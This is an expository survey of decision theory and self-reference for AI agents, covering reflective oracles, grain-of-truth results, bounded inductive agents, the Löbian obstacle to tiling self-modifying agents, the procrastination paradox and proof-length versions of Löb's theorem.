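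This works, but the agent must be able to tell whether such a proof exists, and an unlimited search for one may never end. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes a version of the proof-searching agent that avoids endless searches by consulting a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether programs stop. According to a comment under *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, later versions do without the oracle by using a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

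An agent can also evaluate each action as if someone had set it from outside, without asking what it will actually do. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* takes roughly this approach. One reader replied that it amounts to causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an action only by what it causes. The approach works for the two bills, but the reader doubted that it would handle other problems that proof-searching agents were meant to solve, such as that of a forgetful driver who faces the same choice at more than one exit.

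### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues accept causal decision theory and ask how an agent could predict a world that contains agents like itself. Their answer is a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. This one takes a program *M* and a fraction *p*, and answers whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* can flip coins, and it can also call the same oracle. The rules are:

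- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may pick one at random.

These rules cover programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1. A stronger version also covers programs that may run forever, and lets the oracle count the probability of never stopping toward either output.

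Random answers prevent the diagonal agent from creating a contradiction. Suppose *M* asks the oracle whether *M* returns 1 more than half the time, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, then *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below 1/2, *M* returns 1 more than half the time, so the rules require the oracle always to answer 1, which contradicts *q* being below 1/2. When *q* is above 1/2, *M* returns 1 less than half the time, so the rules require the oracle always to answer 0, which contradicts *q* being above 1/2. Only *q* = 1/2 is consistent, so *M* returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The oracle is right about these odds but does not reveal which value *M* will return.

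It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once, since each answer depends on programs that depend on other answers. The contrary program alone illustrates the idea of the proof. On a graph with *q* on the horizontal axis and the answer the rules require on the vertical axis, the required answer is 1 when *q* is below one half and 0 when it is above. A consistent oracle needs a point where the required answer equals *q*, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. A jump straight from 1 to 0 would skip the diagonal, but allowing every probability at the threshold fills the jump with a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at one half.

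The general proof does this for all programs at once. A candidate solution is a list that gives, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for each program, the probability that it returns 1. The oracle's rules, plus the effect of running each program one step further, determine which revisions of the list are allowed. Because the oracle can randomise at the threshold, any mixture of two allowed revisions is also allowed. This is one of the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem then guarantees a list that is an allowed revision of itself, and this list is a reflective oracle.

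An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the utilities of the world with the agent's output replaced by 0 or by 1. Write a program *E* that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2

and let the agent do whatever the oracle answers about *E* with a threshold of one half. In the five-and-ten problem, say that action 1 is taking the $10, with utility 1, and that taking the $5 has utility 0.5. *E* then returns 1 with probability 0.75, the oracle answers 1, and the agent takes the $10. If the world contains other agents of this type, each of them also makes a single call to the oracle, so nothing loops. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own. In Matching Pennies both play heads half the time, and the randomness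 comes from the oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents in that result start out with a correct model of one another. Learning agents have to discover how the others behave, and they can do so only if their beliefs include the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if the players act optimally on their beliefs and those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to what the others really do.

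Large sets of strategies where this holds are hard to find, because the best response to the set must also belong to it, and an agent that reasons about a set of strategies usually has to be more powerful than any of them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever the players believe about each other's fixed round, the best response is another strategy of the same kind. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

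Leike and colleagues' solution is the set of all strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. This set contains every ordinary computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs over the set. In an unknown environment, an agent that plays optimally given its beliefs may still do badly, because if it fears an irreversible mistake, it may never explore enough to find out that it was wrong. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they approach a Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the rules of the game at first.

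In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. They supply that proof and extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, weighs every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it can't appear among its own hypotheses. A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from a learned model of its own behaviour, instead of planning them all, and chooses the current action that does best given that prediction. Earlier results about Self-AIXI assumed that its policy belonged to the set of policies it was learning about, without giving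 a set where this was true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it is true for the reflective-oracle set.

An agent that can represent itself may still not trust its future choices. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an agent on an island that could easily swim to a better one, but could also choose to sink after jumping in. If it isn't sure that it would swim, it may never jump, and so never learn that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent nearly certain of its own policy acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. This error is close to the one in the five-and-ten problem, and it can occur even though the agent gives every finite history some probability and so never divides by zero.

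### How far this is from a step budget

Nobody can build a reflective oracle. The original existence proof gives no procedure for finding one, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of answers that converge on the right one, though nobody can tell at any given moment whether it has run for long enough.

Their program builds the oracle in stages. At stage *k* it considers tables of answers to the first *k* questions, where each answer is a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^*k*, and checks the tables by running the relevant programs for *k* steps. Each check is finite, but at stage 10 there are about 10^30 possible tables. A scheduler limited to a million steps can't check that many, and if it stops early, it has no guarantee about its answer.

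The oracle also removes a problem that a bounded agent would have to solve, which is how to reason about large computations with a small one. An agent with access to the oracle can ask for the odds of any other agent's actions, even those of an agent that does far more computation. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can help with this problem at all, since an agent with unlimited computation never has to ration its thinking or use a calculator.

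*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* sketches a computable version in which every call in a chain is subject to a limit set at the start. Without that limit, an oracle can't be accurate even if it only has to cover programs that run quickly relative to the length of their input. A program could run a long computation for *n* steps and, if it hasn't finished, query the oracle about what the same program would do with 2^*n* steps. Each program in the chain would be fast relative to its input, but together they could simulate a computation of any length. The author describes the results as about two hours' work, and a commenter found the existence proof less than rigorous. Even if the proof holds, the oracle could solve very hard problems, so computing its answers would probably take far longer than running the programs that call it.

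The assumption that all the agents share one oracle is another difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for separate players but more sensible for a single agent modelling itself.

### Testing promises instead of deriving consequences

Oesterheld and colleagues do without the oracle. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and doesn't try to derive what would follow from each action. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. To count as a boundedly rational inductive agent, it has to meet two conditions:

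- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the offer that punishes self-knowledge, one hypothesis is "take the safe option and expect 1/2". The safe option always yields the expected 1/2, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate at least 1/2, and to earn that much on average it has to take the safe option almost always. The same argument works for the two bills. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and predicts a reward of $10 passes every test, so the agent can't keep believing indefinitely that the bill is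 worthless.

The agent runs an auction to decide which hypothesis to test. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its current wealth. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one with little wealth eventually gets another chance. For example, hypothesis number *i* might receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis then gets an unlimited amount over time, while the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

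This agent is computable, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved almost exactly how much time it needs. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, up to a constant factor, the agent can run within that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. The extra factor is necessary because, without it, one of the hypotheses would have time to compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise more than the agent's estimate. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it. The diagonal construction still applies, but it only forces the agent to be slightly slower than its hypotheses.

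The guarantee holds only in the limit. Suppose one option's reward is the 10^100th binary digit of pi and another's is 0.6. Nobody can feasibly compute that digit, so the sensible choice is 0.6. The agent learns to choose that way over many similar bets, but it may choose badly on any particular early one. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program would do well from the start, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such programs are generally hard to design.

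The theory also defines rewards only for options that the agent takes, which avoids the need to define the reward an untaken option would have given. The agent aims for the best reward in the current round and ignores effects on later rounds. It tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation, which is harmless for small bets but not for a self-modification that the agent can't undo.

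## Trusting a successor that reasons in the same system

An agent that can't undo a self-modification has to judge the change before making it. The strictest test it can apply is to demand a proof that the change is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents examines what happens when the changed agent will also demand proofs in the same formal system.

In his announcement of the paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why proofs are attractive for self-modification. A change that has only passed tests may still cause a disaster. If each change carries an independent 1% risk, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred changes unharmed. A proof adds no such risk as long as its axioms are true. Early self-modification also takes place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

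### The missing step

The parent in the paper is an agent with a goal, and it reasons in a formal system T. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it will either have no effect that matters or achieve the goal. Building a successor is an action like any other. Suppose the scheduler is considering a successor that has a better search routine and follows the same rule about proofs. It might reason like this:

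1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.
4. So building the successor is safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because it covers all of the successor's actions without predicting any of them. But the parent can act on the argument only if T proves every line, and line 2 is the soundness schema for T.

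□P means "T proves P". The parent can prove "if the successor takes action *b*, then □(*b* is safe)", but it needs to prove "if the successor takes action *b*, then *b* is safe". This step requires □P → P, where P is "*b* is safe", and by Löb's theorem T proves □P → P only if T proves P. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action open to the successor is safe, and could no longer leave that work to the successor.

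The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about any sufficiently strong system:

- (a) If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
- (b) T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- (c) T proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential sentences provides such an L for any P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. T can then prove each of these lines:

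1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in an agent built much like the scheduler's proposer and gate. An untrusted "suggester" offers an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback if the proof is invalid. Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback.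 The agent itself can't use that argument to approve a successor with the same design, or even to justify leaving its own code unchanged, which the model also treats as a choice of successor.

The obstacle affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing as a Gödel machine with the same axioms. The machine can't prove that those axioms are consistent, and if they are inconsistent, it could approve anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that because the machine can't rule out this outcome, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

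### Trust as a countdown

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 plus the schema for T+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in T+1 can prove line 2 of the argument for a successor that reasons in T, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because neither system proves its own soundness. But the successor's system is weaker than its parent's, and the successor can only trust agents whose systems are weaker still.

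Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It can rewrite itself seven times, but the last version reasons in ZFC alone and can't use the same argument to justify an eighth rewrite.

Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. The system T+ω contains the soundness schemas of T, T+1, T+2 and every other finite level. An agent that uses it can trust a successor at any finite level, but each later successor must use a lower level, so the chain still ends after finitely many steps. The same is true of larger infinite levels, because the ordinals that number the levels contain no infinite descending sequence.

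A designer could use the countdown as a deliberate limit. An agent started at T+7 would get seven changes without a counter in its code. But the countdown restricts only changes that require general trust in a successor's proofs. An agent at the end of the countdown could still approve a successor whose behaviour it can verify directly, such as a fixed routine that provably never double-books. The countdown also limits the number of rewrites but not their size, so a single rewrite could replace everything except the logic. And it works only while the agent keeps its rule about proofs. A counter in the fixed core is a simpler way to enforce the same number and doesn't weaken the agent's mathematics.

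In the hydra game, which Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris published in 1982, a player keeps cutting heads off a branching monster, which grows back more of them each round. Even so, every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for each particular hydra height, but it has no single proof that covers all heights. PA+1 does, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height, and the soundness schema lets it conclude that all of those proofs are correct. A successor that moves down from PA+1 to PA therefore loses the ability to verify some programs that always finish.

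Few scheduling routines would need such a proof. A designer can also make ZFC the bottom level, as in the seven-rewrite example, and ZFC is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. But the designer then has to trust the levels above ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares note that these are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove there is one, though set theorists commonly assume there is.

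### Descending without a bottom

The countdown ends because it has a lowest level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first partial solution avoids this with an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. An agent therefore never runs out of successors to trust, although no system trusts itself.

The definition looks circular, since each system refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of systems fits such a definition.

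The simplest version is inconsistent. All the systems have the same form, so adding one to every index turns a proof of "0 = 1" in T₀ into a proof of "0 = 1" in T₁. T₀ proves this, and it also proves that T₁ is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

To block this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put a condition on the trust. Let ψ(*n*) be the statement that the number *n* does not encode a proof of "0 = 1" in ZFC. The system Tₙ consists of PA plus an axiom of this form for every formula φ:

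ψ(*n*) → ∀*x* (□ₙ₊₁φ(*x*) → φ(*x*))

Here □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Tₙ₊₁". Each system can check its own ψ(*n*) by a finite calculation and then trust the next system completely. But shifting the indices requires ψ(*n*) for all *n* at once. This amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which PA can't prove.

The new systems are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. Some axiom used in the proof would have to be false. The axioms of arithmetic are true, so the false one would be a trust axiom, which is false only if ψ(0) holds and T₁ proves something false. The proof in T₁ would then also use a false trust axiom, so ψ(1) would hold and T₂ would prove something false, and so on for every *n*. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore imply that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument, so if T₀ proved a contradiction, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if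 it is consistent.

But T₀ proves a false statement. Adding "ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*" as an axiom would let T₀ shift the indices again and make it inconsistent. T₀ therefore disproves that axiom, which means it proves that ZFC contains a contradiction. For any particular number, it can verify that the number does not encode the contradiction, yet it also proves that some number does. If the scheduler reasoned in T₀, it could prove that the plan "start the urgent job as soon as a search for a contradiction in ZFC succeeds" would eventually start the job.

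A better condition than ψ wouldn't fix this. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every system in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the systems have only nonstandard models. This means that no system's axioms are all true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of structures with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

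An agent can avoid false beliefs if it limits its trust in its successor. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein constructs an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements. According to Fallenstein and Soares, each theory proves that the next is correct about statements of the form "for every time *t*, a computable check succeeds". If the world is computable, the check can be that the AI has not destroyed the world up to time *t*. An agent can then justify rewriting itself any number of times.

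They also fit a comparison of expected utilities into this form by giving later rewards less weight, so that the total is finite. The claim that the new plan is at least as good as the fallback then becomes a claim about every pair of finite periods. For each pair, the new plan's rewards over the first period, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, must be at least the fallback's rewards over the second period. If the utilities and weights are rational and computable, a program can check each case.

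According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. 2-consistency rules out contradictions and also some of the false statements that a contradiction-free theory could still prove. An agent that builds successors by running a program produces a sequence that a program can list. So if each system must trust the next enough to prove it 2-consistent, the agent needs either a countdown that eventually ends the sequence or systems that prove something false.

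### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, the second partial solution in the 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for some whole number, but the axioms don't specify which. The system Tκ has an axiom of this form for every formula φ:

κ > 0 → ∀*x* (□φ(*x*) → φ(*x*)[κ∖κ−1])

Here □ means "provable in Tκ", and the square brackets mean that κ−1 replaces κ throughout φ. If κ is positive and Tκ proves φ about κ, then φ is also true of κ−1.

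An induction shows that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

- When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the axiom holds automatically.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is *n*. Everything Tκ proves is then true when κ is *n*. Now let κ be *n* + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true of *n*, which is now κ−1, as the axiom requires. Whether φ has a proof doesn't depend on the value of κ, because a proof is only a string of symbols.

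Tκ is therefore consistent, and unlike T₀ it proves no false statements about ordinary numbers. It doesn't violate Löb's theorem. To prove □P → P for a sentence P that doesn't mention κ, it would have to prove that κ is positive, and it can't, because the axioms also hold when κ is 0.

The parent and its successor each take an action only if Tκ proves that the action is safe for κ steps. To build the successor, the parent must therefore prove that building it is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, building the successor takes the first step, leaving κ−1. The successor will take only actions that Tκ proves safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets the parent conclude that they are safe for κ−1. Together these cover all κ steps, so the parent can approve a successor with exactly the same standard as its own. People studying the agent from outside know that the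 theorem holds for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps.

The agent can't draw that conclusion. It reasons about an unspecified number that it can't prove is positive, and it's unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe this. The goal must also be one that can be stated for a limited number of steps, such as never double-booking a machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer their two solutions only as evidence that the obstacle isn't absolute, not as realistic sets of beliefs for an agent.

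### The procrastination paradox

The obstacle stops an agent from trusting a successor with the same rule, even though that successor would be safe. But such trust can also justify a terrible decision, so the obstacle may not be just a defect of formal logic.

In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either outcome would achieve its goal, so it concludes that it doesn't need to press the button now. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

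An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately, because the Löbian obstacle stops it from trusting the argument for waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Using probabilities doesn't necessarily prevent the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic by Christiano and others, intended to avoid the obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* applies the paradox to reflective oracles. A program could follow the chain of successors and return 1 as soon as one presses the button. If they all wait, the program runs forever, but the oracle may treat it as returning 1. The oracle can then consistently report that waiting is as good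 as pressing.

| Reasoning system | Can the agent put off the button forever? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T with its own soundness schema | Yes | Every version trusts the next |
| ZFC alone | No | The agent can't justify waiting |
| Countdown from T+7 | No | It can wait seven times, then has to press |
| Descending schemas T₀, T₁, … | Yes | The chain of trust has no end |
| Sound endless sequence | No | The trust doesn't cover claims that something will eventually happen |
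| Parametric polymorphism | No | "Pressed within κ steps" must hold even if κ is 0 |
| Christiano's probabilistic logic | Yes | The agent trusts its later probabilities |
| Reflective oracles | Yes | An endless wait can count as success |

One commenter on the post about reflective oracles thinks the paradox is only a faulty induction. Each agent passes the job on, but there is no last agent to do it. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, the button does get pressed, so the commenter doubts that endless procrastination would happen in practice. The commenter seems right about that, but a system that accepts the faulty induction also proves false statements, which an agent might use for other decisions. A very distant deadline also helps little if the delay does harm that the goal leaves out.

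### Programs that are asked about chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) reduces the subject to programs that answer two kinds of question: whether they would like some chocolate, and whether they accept another program as a successor, given its source code. A program is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Any other program is a loser. For simplicity, each program can consult an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence.

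Some winners are easy to write. One accepts chocolate and refuses every successor, but it can never improve. Another accepts only exact copies of itself, so it rejects a version with a trivial difference in the code. A third, more useful program accepts any program that PA proves to be a winner, but it can't accept itself, because that would require a proof that everything PA proves about winners is true.

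Now suppose program X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X can accept itself, but it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate. To see why, let P be the quoted sentence. If PA proves P, then X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and P is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P for every Y.

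Counting steps repairs the rule. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. X can't lose in one step, because it always accepts chocolate. If PA is sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then its successors can't lose in two steps, and so on. Löb's theorem no longer causes trouble, because if X accepts Y and can't lose in *n* steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in *n* − 1 steps, which is one short of what the rule requires.

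This X accepts itself, modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. However, the argument that X is a winner assumes that PA is sound. The programmer makes that assumption, and X never has to prove it.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what the program has to prove about its successor. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The program accepts a successor exactly when it can prove the successor good. To accept itself, it has to show that every successor it accepts has such a proof, which is trivial because it accepts no others. It never has to show that those proofs are correct. Someone outside who trusts the proof system can again conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

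The post calls this solution brittle because the program rejects a harmless variant that accepts a successor after finding a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To approve the variant, the program would have to infer "a proof exists" from "it is provable that a proof exists", which is another instance of the soundness schema. The post suggests that trusting proofs of limited length would be enough here.

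Both solutions benefit from the neat separation between questions about chocolate and questions about successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already noted that an agent can easily avoid the obstacle by judging its internal and external actions by different standards. An external action would have to achieve the goal, while an internal change would only have to leave an agent that provably follows the same rules. They reject this separation for real agents because an agent forbidden to change itself in some way could build an external device to make the change, and even attaching a new processor is both an internal and an external action.

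Merging the two standards carelessly doesn't work. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is safe or if the agent can prove it is acceptable. Then "if it is provably acceptable, it is acceptable" is true by definition, so by Löb's theorem, every action is acceptable.

### Which requirements remain unmet

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent that trusts its successors without predicting their exact actions (the Vingean principle), approves successors very similar to itself (the tiling principle), and treats itself as an ordinary part of the world (the naturalistic principle). They also want a rule for choosing actions that works under uncertainty and with limited computing power.

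Their formal agents satisfy the Vingean principle, but they satisfy the tiling principle only with the strange beliefs that the two partial solutions require.

The naturalistic principle is harder to satisfy once the agents have sensors, because the successor will learn things that its parent doesn't know. The parent could check that the successor is safe for every combination of readings, but twenty on-off sensors have over a million combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead propose that the parent prove that true sensor data can't make the successor unsafe, which requires full set theory. The parent's own parent then needs a stronger set theory, so each generation must again use a weaker theory than the one before it. They expect parametric polymorphism to solve this but didn't write out a proof.

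The rule for choosing actions is still missing. In logic, learning something new never invalidates a proof, so the worst an untrusted proposer can do is withhold good actions. With probabilities, it can also get bad actions approved by withholding information. Suppose the gate approves any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The gate calculates an average of $30 and approves the bet, even if the proposer already knows that the coin landed tails and the bet will pay only $10. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's patch requires the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, and their formalism can't assign a probability to anything the agent hasn't observed yet. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but didn't go on to show that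 such agents tile.

Limited computing power is a separate problem. Yudkowsky wrote in his announcement that the paper offers no satisfactory replacement for choosing the best of all possible actions, whether by accepting any action above a threshold or by switching whenever a better one turns up.

In the announcement, Yudkowsky also says that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compares it to describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power. He argues that someone who can't give such a description is confused about chess, even though the description is a long way from Deep Blue. He admits that the analogy may not hold for self-modification.

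A critic in the comments argues that there may be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them is unlikely to be relevant. The critic suggests that a self-improving AI could just as well be modeled as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replies that a crude formal model lets people state exactly what it can't do, and that a paper on economies that reproduce themselves with stable prices would be interesting for the same reason.

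The obstacle arises whenever an agent's gate requires a proof of safety and the only argument for the successor's safety is that the successor's gate requires proofs in the same system. The critic has a point about the formalism as a whole, which assumes a deterministic world and unlimited search for proofs, but the obstacle depends on very little of that. Fallenstein and Soares make a similar case for studying it. They say that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that an agent that aims to be very confident about its successor's code will probably use some form of formal logic.

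## Whether proof-length limits or weaker logics remove the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents can search for proofs of any length, and Löb's theorem is about what a system can prove without a length limit. A bounded reflective agent considers only proofs within a length limit, so it escapes the theorem for any single limit. A similar problem returns when the agent looks for one argument that covers every limit. Other proposals weaken the logic instead of limiting proof length.

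### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

Let □ₖP mean "T has a proof of P that is at most *k* characters long". If the scheduler's successor acts only on such proofs, the scheduler needs to prove □ₖP → P instead of □P → P. T can prove this for any particular *k* and P, because there are finitely many strings of up to *k* characters. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P, which implies □ₖP → P. If none is, T can prove that □ₖP is false by checking every string, which also implies □ₖP → P.

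But a proof that checks every string is far too long to use. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100^50 strings of length 50 alone. Shorter proofs may exist, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that proving a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. Its example is AntiBot, a program that chooses between two actions, C and D. AntiBot looks for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it will choose D. If it finds one, it chooses C, and otherwise D. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because AntiBot would then choose C. The search therefore fails and AntiBot chooses D, but no proof of this fits in *k* characters.

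Logicians have studied how long these proofs must be for consistency statements. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction. T can prove Con(*n*) for each *n* separately. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the proof needs at least *n*^ε characters, for some fixed ε above zero. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reports that a proof of polynomial length always exists. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Friedman's bound also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T had one proof that covered every *n*, it could prove each Con(*n*) by substituting the number, which adds only about log *n* characters. For large *n*, the resulting proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

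An agent with a large budget can therefore verify that a successor with a much smaller one won't prove a contradiction. If the proof took *n*² characters, a parent with a budget of a million could check a successor with a budget of a thousand, which could check one with a budget of about thirty, so budgets would again shrink with each successor. To approve a successor with its own budget, the parent would need a proof of Con(*n*) in about *n* characters, and according to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether one exists.

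A successor with stronger axioms is probably harder to check. Pudlák conjectures that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(*n*) for a sufficiently stronger theory. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that, if the conjecture is right, a proof of Con(*n*) for the stronger theory rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

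### Löb's theorem with a budget

A parent would prefer one short argument that works for every budget. Critch (2016), then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such arguments. Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be the maximum proof length, where *f* is an increasing computable function. Suppose that for some *k*₁, T proves

∀*k* > *k*₁ (□_f(k) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*])

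Then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that T proves

∀*k* > *k*₂ *p*[*k*]

The theorem requires *f*(*k*) to eventually exceed *e*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*, where *e*(*n*) is the number of characters T needs to verify a proof of length *n*. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that *e* is linear. In that case *f* only has to grow faster than log *k*, which a budget of *k* characters easily does.

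The logarithm comes from writing *k* down. A million has 20 binary digits and a billion has 30, so a budget a thousand times larger takes only ten more digits to write. The proof uses a second, smaller limit *g*(*k*), which grows faster than log *k* but slowly enough that *e*(*g*(*k*)) stays well below *f*(*k*):

1. Construct a sentence ψ[*k*] that is equivalent to "if ψ[*k*] has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*[*k*]".
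2. Suppose ψ[*k*] has such a proof. T can verify that proof and combine the result with ψ[*k*] to derive *p*[*k*]. For large *k*, the whole derivation fits in *f*(*k*) characters.
3. By the theorem's assumption, *p*[*k*] is then true. So if ψ[*k*] has a short proof, *p*[*k*] is true. This is exactly what ψ[*k*] says, so ψ[*k*] is true for every large *k*.
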